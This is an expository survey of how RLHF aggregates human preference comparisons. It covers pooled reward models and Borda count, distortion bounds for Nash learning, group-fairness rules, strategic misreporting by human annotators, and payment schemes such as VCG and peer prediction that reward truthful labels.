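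Nobody observes complete preferences, so the developer has to construct the set from comparisons. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and exact population shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore approximate one. They train one reward model on the observed shares, calculate the remaining error, train the next model on that error, and then readjust all the weights. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to get a lower calibration error than any single fixed ranking could, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

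That comparison somewhat favors the method. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model also produces probabilities between 0 and 1, but these were discarded in the benchmark, where a single reward model was treated as a ranking. One of the four datasets also used scores from other models in place of human votes. Sampling error also limits how low the measured error can go. With four annotators and a true 60/40 split, even a perfectly calibrated set would have an expected squared error of 0.24/4 = 0.06 relative to the observed share.

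A set of reward models can be perfectly calibrated on every pair of answers and still represent the wrong population, because pairwise votes don't show how each person ranks all the answers. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. In a second population, half rank them y, x, z and half rank them z, x, y. Every pairwise vote is 50/50 in both populations. But y is nobody's last choice in the first population, where it might be a good compromise, and is the last choice of half the people in the second.

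With a calibrated set of reward models, the developer can pick one at random, with each model's probability equal to its weight. The developer could also show users several answers, or let them choose the model that suits them. But the weights reflect only the annotators, so a group that never labelled anything has no weight, and if the annotators' identities are gone, the developer can't adjust the weights to match the users.

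Small groups may also lose their weight in a later step. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the average annotator far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. This can exclude extreme or harmful views, but also a small community with unusual preferences, because the definition of an outlier depends only on how often a reward model disagrees with annotators.

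### Whether to filter out disagreement

Developers have good reasons to remove some disagreement before training. If annotators are supposed to apply the designers' judgment or establish a fact, a dissenting label is often a mistake. A label from someone with no opinion adds noise to the reward model. Disputed items can also distort benchmarks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. An assistant that consistently refused such requests would therefore lose points for taking one side of an open question. The researchers recommend that general tests of ability use only items on which people agree.

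The case for filtering by disagreement alone is much weaker for training. The public version of HelpSteer2 and HPSv3's training set both leave out pairs with high disagreement. With five annotators, requiring unanimity would discard 41% of the items on which 90% of the population agrees and keep 6% of those on which the population is evenly divided.

Removing contested pairs does not make the reward model neutral on contested topics. Users will still ask about politics, religion and risky medicines, and the model will score answers to those questions by extrapolating from pairs on which annotators agreed. If annotators liked detailed answers on uncontroversial topics, for example, the model may favour detail where many users would prefer a refusal. The developer would have no labels for detecting this problem.

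Removing inconsistent annotators is more defensible than removing contested items, but it isn't neutral either. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, many majority verdicts flipped, partly because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful. Those annotators may be more careful, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could produce part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to a better reward model.

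A developer can avoid some of these problems by filtering on evidence of why annotators disagree. The developer can use questions with a clear right answer to identify careless annotators without penalising unusual values. For contested questions, asking a few dozen people again, with a "no preference" option, would show whether their views are stable enough to count as disagreement. If they are, deleting the minority's labels settles a conflict between users in the majority's favour, and the developer should make that choice openly through the aggregation rule.

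## What happens when all comparisons are pooled into one reward model

Many developers put everyone's comparisons into one dataset, fit a single Bradley-Terry model and train the system on its scores, without explicitly choosing an aggregation rule. Pooling is itself an aggregation rule, because when annotators disagree, the fitted scores necessarily favour some preferences over others.

### Why a pooled fit ranks answers by Borda count

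Suppose a developer collects unlimited comparisons for a single prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers, and the reward model can give each answer any reward. The developer draws both answers in each pair independently from one distribution, in which answer z has probability D(z). Let p(x over z) be the share of comparisons between x and z that x wins.

The maximum likelihood fit adjusts each reward r(x) until no small change would make the observed choices more probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer x,

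Σ D(z) × σ(r(x) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) × p(x over z),

where both sums run over all answers z. The right-hand side is x's average win rate, which is its Borda count. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for x. It is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for the case where every pair is equally likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the short proof above for any D.

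For example, suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone follows their ranking in every comparison, and all pairs are equally common.

| Answer | Average win rate against the other two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 20% | −1.24 |

If 60% of people prefer A to B but everyone prefers B to C, a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons can give B the highest reward. In one such case, the fitted rewards imply that B beats A 58% of the time, although it wins only 40%. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those preferred by a narrower but firmer majority. Favouring B can improve welfare if the 40% who prefer it strongly dislike A. Critics object that Borda count also rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

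Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A beats both other answers by majority, so this step, which looks like data cleaning, changes the winner from B to A.

The last stage of training can magnify small differences in reward. With the penalty λ on distance from the starting model, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

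(its starting probability) × exp(r/λ).

At λ = 0.1, B's lead of 0.31 multiplies its probability relative to A's by more than 20.

The link to Borda count holds if the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same language model. It can fail if some answers are compared with a different mix of alternatives than others, because the averages in the equation then use different weights for each answer. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the result to that case. They worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with the same kind of fit, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. The equivalence is also only approximate in practice, because a real reward model is a neural network with parameters shared across answers.

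### How small gains can outvote a large loss

Suppose x is a brief answer about a medicine and y is the same answer with an allergy warning. For 70% of users the warning is a slight nuisance, so they get utility 1 from x and 0.8 from y. The other 30% need the warning and get 0 from x and 1 from y. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model with temperature parameter β = 5.

Someone in the majority picks x with probability σ(5 × 0.2) = 0.731, and someone in the minority picks it with probability σ(−5) = 0.007. The share of comparisons that x wins is therefore

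0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514.

The pooled model gives x the higher reward. But x has an average utility of 0.70 and y has an average utility of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, so the chosen answer is worse by 0.16.

The error comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A gain of 0.2 raises a person's chance of picking x by 23 points, from 50% to 73%. A loss of 1 is five times as large but lowers the chance by only 49 points, because the chance can't fall below zero. If the curve were a straight line, x's win rate would be one half plus a constant times its average advantage in utility, and enough comparisons would always identify the better answer.

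The curve is nearly straight when β is small. At β = 1, the same users would pick x only 47% of the time, and the pooled model would correctly prefer y. So when people choose less reliably, the developer can learn more about the strength of their preferences, but needs more comparisons to average out the noise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly harms students who need the money.

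A better fitting procedure can't solve this in general. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that with only two annotators and two answers, any method that uses pooled comparisons can produce an estimate arbitrarily far from the average reward, even with unlimited data. *MixDPO* (2026) models the strength of preference as a distribution that varies between comparisons. Because the labels don't record strength directly, this adds information only if the assumed form of the distribution is roughly right.

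### The loss no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst-case distortion of a method, where distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. They assume that each user is drawn independently at random from the population and supplies one or more comparisons, and that the number of users grows without limit.

In the allergy example the distortion is 0.86/0.70, or 1.23. The ratio depends on the level of utility as well as the gaps between options. If the majority got 0.2 from x and nothing from y, everyone would still vote the same way, but the average utility would be 0.14 for x and 0.30 for y, and the distortion would be 2.1.

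Their proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population in which every comparison is a coin flip. Suppose there are many answers, and one of them, a, is worth 1 to about 20% of users, who get nothing from any other answer. The remaining 80% get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. At β = 5, a wins against any other answer with probability

0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.50.

The other answers also split evenly against each other. The average utility of a is 0.199, compared with 0.080 for the rest, but nothing in the labels shows which answer is a. With a long list of answers, any method will almost certainly choose one of the others and deliver about 2.5 times less than it could have. Making the majority's small utility even smaller pushes the ratio towards

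(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 for large β.

This argument covers every method when each user supplies one comparison. With several comparisons per user, a sophisticated method might detect that a few people always choose *a*. The bound still applies to any method that gives at most an even share of the probability to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority. Pooled reward learning and its main rival both have this property.

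That rival is Nash learning from human feedback. It fits no reward at all and looks instead for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in direct comparisons, which is a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that it matches the unavoidable loss exactly. By definition, it wins at least half its comparisons against the system with the highest average utility. At β = 5, they show that the win rate of any lottery π against another lottery π* is at most

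0.5 + 1.25 × W(π) − 0.493 × W(π*),

where W is average utility. A win rate of at least 0.5 therefore requires W(π*)/W(π) to be no more than 1.25/0.493 = 2.53.

For Borda count, the proof uses the same kind of bound twice, because the winner and the best answer may owe their scores to comparisons with third answers. This squares the factor:

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Worst-case distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for a pooled reward model |
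|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst-case distortion for pooling may be lower than the figure in the last column, but for large β it is at least about β, twice the figure for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick the worst possible answer over the best about 1% of the time, which gives β ≈ 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning. They consider that distortion reasonable for a worst case, but it means a system could deliver as little as 43% of the achievable welfare.

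### What a small panel adds

All these figures assume an unlimited supply of new users. For a finite sample, Gölz and colleagues add an error term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of users. More comparisons from each user reduce this error only up to a point, just as a thousand labels from one annotator are much less informative than labels from a thousand people.

The allergy example shows how the two sources of error combine. Suppose 40 annotators each supply so many labels that their choice probabilities are known exactly. The pooled model picks x whenever fewer than 31.9% of the panel (12 people or fewer) need the warning. If 30% of users need it, a panel of 40 wrongly picks x 58% of the time, and a very large panel always would. If 35% of users need it, a very large panel would correctly pick y, but a panel of 40 would still pick x 31% of the time. Hiring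 more annotators therefore makes the error more likely when 30% of users need the warning and less likely when 35% do.

### When training must stay close to the starting model

Developers limit how far training can move a language model, so the pooled reward also has to compare answers the model can actually reach. This can make the loss much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, which at β = 5 could look like this:

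| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose c appears in the comparison data about 150 times as often as a or b. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Because of the minority's strong preference, b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, while a wins 3.2%, so the pooled model gives b a slightly higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never produces c, training mostly shifts probability from a to b and yields as little as 0.03 instead of 0.194.

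The ratio here is 6.5, and in the general construction it grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues also show that the pooled model's distortion can be unlimited if the two answers in a pair are correlated. Nash learning's distortion stays at about β/2 in all these cases, because it compares its lottery directly with every other available lottery.

Later results are considerably more favorable to pooling. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model produces. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards and find that, in a representative case, its distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability in the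 starting model. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, the same order as for Nash learning.

In the three-answer case, a developer who drew pairs from the starting model would mostly see a compared with b, and a would win 71% of those comparisons. This is a good reason to collect labels on answers from the model the developer is about to train. Reusing a public dataset such as MultiPref, whose answers come from six other models, risks a larger mismatch. But matching the distributions doesn't fix the allergy example, where the problem is the logistic curve.

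### Near-duplicate answers

Borda count averages over the other candidates, so the winner can depend on how many versions of each answer the developer includes. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

In the earlier example with rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, let s be the share of the candidate pool made up of C and its paraphrases. Count a comparison between two versions of the same answer as half a win. A's Borda count then exceeds B's by

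0.1 × (1 − s) − 0.4 × s = 0.1 − 0.5s.

A wins if C's versions make up less than a fifth of the pool, and B wins if they make up more. The winner therefore depends on how many ways the model phrased C, even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting answers when fitting the reward model, so that answers resembling many others count for less in the likelihood and unusual answers count for more. The fitted rewards then track a weighted average win rate, and adding a near-copy of an existing answer has little effect on them. In a test on a single prompt, where language models both wrote and annotated the answers, duplicates changed the ordinary fit significantly more than the weighted one.

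The guarantee requires a measure of distance between answers, such as the distance between numerical representations of their text. It assumes that each annotator's reward changes only gradually with this distance. That is reasonable for synonyms but less so for "take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol", which may be close together because their wording is similar. The theory also assumes that the dataset covers every pair of candidates and reproduces the population's win rates exactly. A panel of 40 won't meet both conditions, so the weights can remove the effect of duplicates without making the panel representative.

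### Protecting the worst-off group

Pooling makes a group's influence depend on how many comparisons its members supply. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) treats this as unfair to minorities even when their preferences are perfectly consistent, and proposes learning separate rewards for different patterns of preference. Doing so narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment.

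Once the developer has separate rewards, they still need a rule for combining them. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the system π that solves

maximise over π the minimum over groups g of r_g(π),

where r_g(π) is group g's average reward. In the allergy example, always giving the brief answer leaves the minority with 0, while always including the warning gives the majority 0.8 and the minority 1. A lottery that includes the warning five times out of six gives both groups 0.83, so the rule chooses that. The average utility of 0.83 is well above the pooled model's 0.70, though slightly below the 0.86 from always including the warning.

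The rule can lower population welfare by much more than this. In the version where the majority gets 0.2 from x and nothing from y, either answer leaves one group with zero. The best lottery for the worst-off group shows x with probability 5/6, which gives both groups 0.17. Always showing y would give an average of 0.30. The calculation doesn't depend on group size, so the rule would choose the same lottery if the minority were one user in a million.

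Comparing rewards between groups is also difficult, because a Bradley-Terry fit determines only differences in reward. The developer must choose a zero point for each group before asking which group is worst off.

Group Robust Preference Optimization instead minimises the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that a group with a smaller loss may still be far from the best result it could have had. A group whose members disagree may have a high loss whatever the system does.

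These methods require each annotator's group membership, either known in advance or inferred by clustering the annotators' labels. The minimum is taken only over groups that have annotators, so members of a group with none may be worse off than the group the rule is meant to protect.

### Giving each view its share

Suppose 51% of people prefer x and 49% prefer y. Without a penalty on distance from the reference model, pooled reward learning and Nash learning both always choose x, and would always choose y if just over one percentage point of people switched. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that each answer's probability should instead be related to the share of people who like it best, w. They require this probability to be at least α × w, where α = 1 means exact proportionality.

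Picking one person at random and using their favourite answer would achieve this exactly, but pairwise comparisons aren't always enough to work out people's favourites. Someone whose favourite is A prefers A to every alternative, so the share of people whose favourite is A can't exceed A's lowest win rate. In the example with rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. These add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares.

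The limits are less informative in the earlier example, where pairwise votes are all 50/50 in both populations but y is nobody's favourite in one and the favourite of half the people in the other. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the whole set of shares consistent with the comparisons and build a lottery from it. The method needs no group labels and limits how much a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting.

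Proportionality is a different goal from high average utility. It also ignores everything below a person's first choice, so a good compromise that is nobody's favourite is not guaranteed any probability. Kim and colleagues also assume that each person has a firm ranking. Applied to the noisy votes in the allergy example, their method would infer a split of 51 to 49 rather than 70 to 30. A lottery with those probabilities has an average utility of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the pooled model and 0.86 for always including the warning.

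The method requires the population's win rates, but not information about who belongs to which group. If a panel leaves out everyone who wants a certain answer, that answer's estimated share is zero, so a lottery that never shows it still looks perfectly proportional.

### A guarantee for every named group

Brodkey and colleagues let the system treat users differently. Before training, the developer lists groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and coffee experts. The algorithm keeps one lottery for each group. When a user compares two answers, the algorithm updates the lotteries of all the groups that user belongs to. A new user gets a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries.

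With enough data, the distortion within each named group is at most the same factor of about β/2, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If members of a group share a favourite answer and training can reach it, the distortion approaches 1. Part of the gain comes from no longer giving everyone the same lottery. If half of users get utility 1 only from x and half only from y, no single lottery can give an average utility above 0.5, but a system given each user's type can achieve 1.

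Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning from the whole population was worse for the worst-off group than random choice. The researchers picked the groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data.

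The theoretical guarantee needs much more data than the coffee study used. Suppose there are four answers and six groups, the distance limit is the one from that study, and the developer wants 95% confidence that no fixed lottery beats the system by more than 55 to 45 within any group. The formula then requires nearly 200,000 sampled users from each group, while each training run in the study used about 3,000 people in total. The proven figure is probably far higher than necessary, but the error does grow as a group gets rarer. For a group that makes up a share p of T sampled users, the error is proportional to 1/√(T × p).

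The developer also has to observe group membership both in training and when people use the system. A random panel of 40 has a 13% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 5% of users, and a 67% chance of missing a group that makes up 1%. If the developer names such a group in advance, it can at least see that it has no data from that group. Otherwise, the guarantee covers the group's members only as part of larger groups, whose average can be high even when the smaller group's is low.

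## Misreporting by annotators and payments for truthful labels

Most guarantees for pooled reward models and their alternatives assume that annotators label honestly. But an annotator who cares about the finished system may get one they like better by labeling dishonestly. The developer then fits the reward model to preferences the annotator doesn't hold.

### What strategyproof means exactly

In the formal definition by Kleine Buening and colleagues, an honest annotator i produces labels L, which are Bradley-Terry choices based on their true rewards. A dishonest one produces labels L′ based on some other reward function r′. Let O be the labels from everyone else. An aggregation rule F is strategyproof if

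E[u_i(F(L, O))] ≥ E[u_i(F(L′, O))]

for every annotator i, every alternative r′ and every possible O. Here u_i is always the annotator's true utility, and the expectation covers the chance element in their own labels.

Because the condition covers every possible O, honesty must be the best choice even for someone who knows what the others have reported, and even if the others are lying. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. A weaker requirement is that honesty be an equilibrium, meaning it is best for each person if everyone else is honest.

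The definition compares reward functions rather than individual labels because Bradley-Terry choices are noisy, and people sometimes pick the answer they like less. Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted to distinguish changing a label to correct such an error from changing it to manipulate the result.

A rule is ε-strategyproof if lying never raises anyone's expected utility by more than ε. One example is averaging annotators' ideal levels on the 0 to 10 scale of caution. If utility falls by 1 for each step between the system's level and a person's ideal, one of k annotators can gain at most 10(k − 1)/k² by lying, which is 1.6 with five annotators, 0.24 with 40 and 0.01 with 1,000. A smaller panel gives each member more influence, and so more reason to lie, and makes the other members' reports easier to guess.

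A small ε limits what one person can gain by lying, but many small lies can still add up. The panel with ideals 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 has an honest average of 5. If everyone exaggerates in their own interest, the reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, with an average of 4. The annotators with ideals 2 and 3 can't push the average any lower, those with ideals 6 and 10 can't push it any higher, and the one with ideal 4 is satisfied. With 200 people at each ideal instead of one, no one can gain more than 0.01 by lying, but the same exaggerated reports are still stable and still move the average from 5 to 4. The developer would also see a panel split between 0 and 10, although only a fifth of its members have either as their ideal.

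### Strategic, careless and malicious annotators

A strategic annotator lies only when lying leads to a system they prefer. Careless annotators want to save effort, and malicious ones want to make the system worse.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models careless annotators much as Cai and Li do, as people who flip a coin on some items and judge the rest properly. Carelessness moves the vote towards 50% but, with enough labels, doesn't change which answer wins. Attackers can change the winner: if 60% of honest labels favour x, attackers who supply a fifth of all labels and always pick y reduce x's share to 48%.

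The remedies differ too. Some training methods tolerate attacks by assuming that only a limited fraction of the labels is corrupt. A strategyproof rule wouldn't prevent these attacks, because an annotator who honestly prefers harmful answers has no need to lie.

For careless annotators, Liu and colleagues propose bonuses based on how consistent a person's labels are with each other. They compare two contracts with an ideal case in which the company can observe quality directly. One pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to measured quality. If the company checks n labels, its shortfall from the ideal shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under the threshold contract and like 1/n under the proportional one, and no contract improves on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checked labels to 400 cuts the shortfall by a little more than half under the threshold contract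 and by three quarters under the proportional one.

These bonuses don't depend on any label being correct, so an honest annotator with unusual tastes can earn them in full, but so can a strategic annotator who consistently imitates someone else.

### Two lies that work

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two annotators and two answers, where each answer is described by two features. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and annotator 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0).

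| | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Annotator 1 after lying | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average the developer sees after the lie | 1/4 | 3/8 |

A rule that maximises average utility picks *a* if both annotators report honestly. Annotator 1 can instead report weights of (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature. The rule then picks *b*, which raises annotator 1's utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the true average from 1/2 to 3/8.

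This lie would be hard to spot in the labels because Annotator 1 does prefer b and only exaggerates how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose b over a in 56% of comparisons if honest and 68% if lying. They would also score higher on a consistency check when lying, because exaggerated preferences produce steadier choices.

Under Borda count, which a pooled reward model follows, annotators can benefit from a different kind of lie. Suppose two annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, and the developer breaks ties in favour of A. With two points for first place and one for second, A and B have 6 points each, so A wins. If one of B's supporters reports B, C, A instead, A drops to 5 points while B keeps 6, and B wins. This annotator has to label C as better than A while believing the opposite.

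If all four annotators do the same to their rival's answer, two report A, C, B and two report B, C, A. Every answer then has 4 points, so C, which all four like least, ties for first, and one stray label in its favour would make it the winner.

### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods can be manipulated. One is Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. With enough labels the estimate becomes exact, so the two-annotator example applies. The other is MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose annotator 2 now has weights (1/2, 1/2), so a gives both people 1/2, while b gives annotator 1 a utility of 3/4 and annotator 2 only 3/8. MaxMin picks a if both are honest. If annotator 1 again claims (1, −1), a appears to give them nothing, so the rule picks b. MaxMin therefore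 gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are. The lie still works if the rule can choose a lottery between the answers, but annotator 1's utility then rises only to 0.64.

Their result that one liar can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad uses a feature that nobody cares about. In a version with eleven annotators, ten put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and none on the others, while the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second. Answer a has features (0.9999, 0, 0) and answer b has features (0, 0.01, 0.99995).

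With honest reports, *a* has a total utility of 0.9999 and *b* has 0.01. The eleventh annotator then claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. This raises *b*'s reported total to 0.99995, so *b* narrowly wins. True total utility falls a hundredfold, while the liar gains only 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes the ratio of *a*'s true total to *b*'s as large as we like.

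The ratio makes the threat look larger than it is. The ten honest annotators have weak preferences, the liar claims one ten times as strong, and average utility falls from 0.09 to 0.001. The possible loss is also limited if the developer forces every reported utility to be between 0 and 1. Suppose a lie changes the winner from a to b, and the liar really does prefer b. The reported total for b must then be at least as high as the total for a. The liar can claim at most 1 more utility from b than from a, so the other annotators together lose at most 1 from the switch. Since the liar gains from it, the panel's average utility falls by at most 1/k, which is 0.2 with five annotators and 0.025 with 40. Ten liars on a panel of 40 who all prefer b could lower it by up to 0.25.

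Some rules for combining annotators' reports don't reduce a liar's influence as the panel grows. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider one such rule in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Each annotator divides 100% between two answers according to how much they like each. The rule takes the lowest share that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one annotator's true opinion is 60–40 and everyone else's is 20–80. The lowest shares are 20% and 40%, so the honest outcome is 33–67. If the first annotator instead reports about 87–13, the lowest shares become 20% and 13%, which rescale to 60–40, that annotator's true opinion. The lie would work equally well with four other annotators or a million.

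### Evidence that people misreport

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite two real examples of misreporting. Some weather forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain, a "wet bias" that Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, gave false answers to screening questions, claiming demographic characteristics, experience or devices they didn't have in order to get better-paid tasks.

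The crowdworkers' case is closer to paid annotation, but they lied for money about who they were. Such lies still matter to a developer who reweights a panel by demographic group, because an annotator who lies about their age gets the wrong weight even if they label every item honestly.

Neither case shows annotators mislabeling answers to steer a model. To do that, an annotator has to care how the model behaves, understand roughly how the developer combines labels, and have some idea of what others will report. A contractor who will never use the product may not care how the model behaves. Volunteers with a political cause, or users rating a system they rely on daily, seem more likely to care.

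A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators are exaggerating, but could test for it by telling a random half of them that their labels will train the model and the other half that theirs won't. If the first group gave noticeably more extreme answers, this would suggest exaggeration. The developer would have to keep its promise to the second group by discarding their labels.

### Charging annotators for their effect on others

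Developers can also try to make honesty pay. Three types of scheme differ in how strong their guarantee is and in whether they assume that a question has one right answer:

| Scheme | What the annotator gets | When honesty is best | Does it assume a shared truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for effect on others | a bill for what their report costs the rest of the panel | whatever others report | no |
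| Pay for agreement | more money the more their rankings match their peers' | if the peers are honest | yes |
| Reweighting by accuracy | more weight if their past reports proved accurate | whatever others report | yes, and the developer must learn it later |

The first type is an old idea from auction theory, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Everyone reports how much they value each possible outcome, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. Each person then pays

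(the highest total the others could have had without this person) − (the total the others get from the chosen outcome).

A person's report can't change the first term. Apart from that constant, their utility after the charge is their own true utility plus the others' reported total. If they report honestly, the organiser picks the outcome that maximises this sum, so lying can't improve on it.

Hao and Duan mention a scheme by Sun and colleagues that uses payments to get honest reports when a developer fine-tunes a system on several people's reward models. The two-annotator example shows how a VCG charge works. If annotator 1 is honest, the developer picks a, which is annotator 2's favourite, so annotator 1 pays nothing and has a utility of 1/2. If annotator 1 lies, the developer picks b. Annotator 2 then gets 0 instead of 1/2, so annotator 1 pays the difference of 1/2 and ends up with 3/4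 − 1/2 = 1/4.

With language models, calculating these charges could take a lot of compute, because the developer has to know which system would have been best without each annotator. For a panel of 40, that could mean 40 extra training runs.

Park and colleagues adapt VCG to annotators who report probabilities for each answer. The developer chooses the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from the reports and charges each person for the extra distance they impose on the others. This needs only simple optimisation, not retraining. They prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy and that the outcome maximises total welfare. Each annotator has their own true opinion, so the scheme doesn't assume a shared truth.

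The same formula makes averaging strategyproof on the caution scale. Suppose each person's loss, in dollars, is the squared distance between the system's level and their ideal. The level with the smallest total loss is the average, 5, and the charges are:

| Annotator's ideal | Charge |
|---|---|
| 2 | $2.25 |
| 3 | $1.00 |
| 4 | $0.25 |
| 6 | $0.25 |
| 10 | $6.25 |

If the annotator with ideal 6 reports honestly, they lose $1 from the system's distance from their ideal and pay a $0.25 charge. Reporting 10 would raise the average to 5.8 and reduce the loss from distance to $0.04, but it would increase the charge to $4.41.

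In this example, each person's charge equals the squared distance between their ideal and the panel's average, divided by k − 1. People with unusual views pay the most, even when they are honest, because the charge is for influence rather than error. The charge falls as the panel grows. Someone five steps from the average pays $6.25 on a panel of five but $0.64 on a panel of 40.

Developers don't normally charge annotators. Park and colleagues suggest a government could impose the charges through taxes, or a company could build them into annotators' pay. Also paying annotators a flat fee wouldn't affect their incentive to be honest. But if the fee is too small to cover the largest charges, people with unusual views may quit, which would make the panel less representative.

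The guarantee also requires the developer to know how much annotators care about the outcome relative to money. If the annotator whose ideal is 6 cares twice as much as the formula assumes, they do best by reporting about 6.8.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction schemes pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each annotator ranks a set of items. For every pair of items and every peer, the annotator gains a point if the two of them order the pair the same way and loses a point if they don't. Four items make six pairs, so if two annotators disagree about only one pair, each earns 5 − 1 = 4 points from the comparison.

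The theory assumes that the items have a true order and that each annotator has a noisy impression of it, more likely to be right than wrong about any pair. If an answer looks better to one annotator, that is evidence that it looks better to others too, so an honest ranking is the most likely to match theirs.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under these conditions. They also prove that, if the peers are honest, an honest annotator is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given level of pay. The guarantee therefore holds for annotators who dislike risk or need a minimum score to be hired again.

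Annotators could also earn the maximum score by all reporting the answers in the order shown on the screen. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each person. Honesty then pays at least as much on average as any strategy that ignores the labels on the answers, and the only such strategy that pays equally well is for everyone to reverse their ranking. Annotators might still coordinate on something they can all see, such as an answer's length. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem in peer review, where reviewers could rank papers by the authors' institutions.

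The assumption of a true order is a serious problem for questions of taste or values. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the more cautious of two answers. An annotator who prefers the franker answer, and knows they are in the minority, expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points per peer for an honest label and +0.4 for a false one, so they are paid more for hiding their view. If they have no idea how others feel, they may reasonably treat their own preference as evidence of what others prefer and report honestly, but they will then earn less than the majority for equally careful work.

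The researchers tested the payments on real tastes, using people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, in groups of 25. The actual rankings generally earned more than random ones, and earnings fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking. The theory would also require actual rankings to be more likely than random ones to reach every level of pay, but at some levels they weren't. The result is encouraging for detecting careless work, since a careless annotator might submit a random ranking. But annotators who know they are in the minority still have an incentive to side with the majority.

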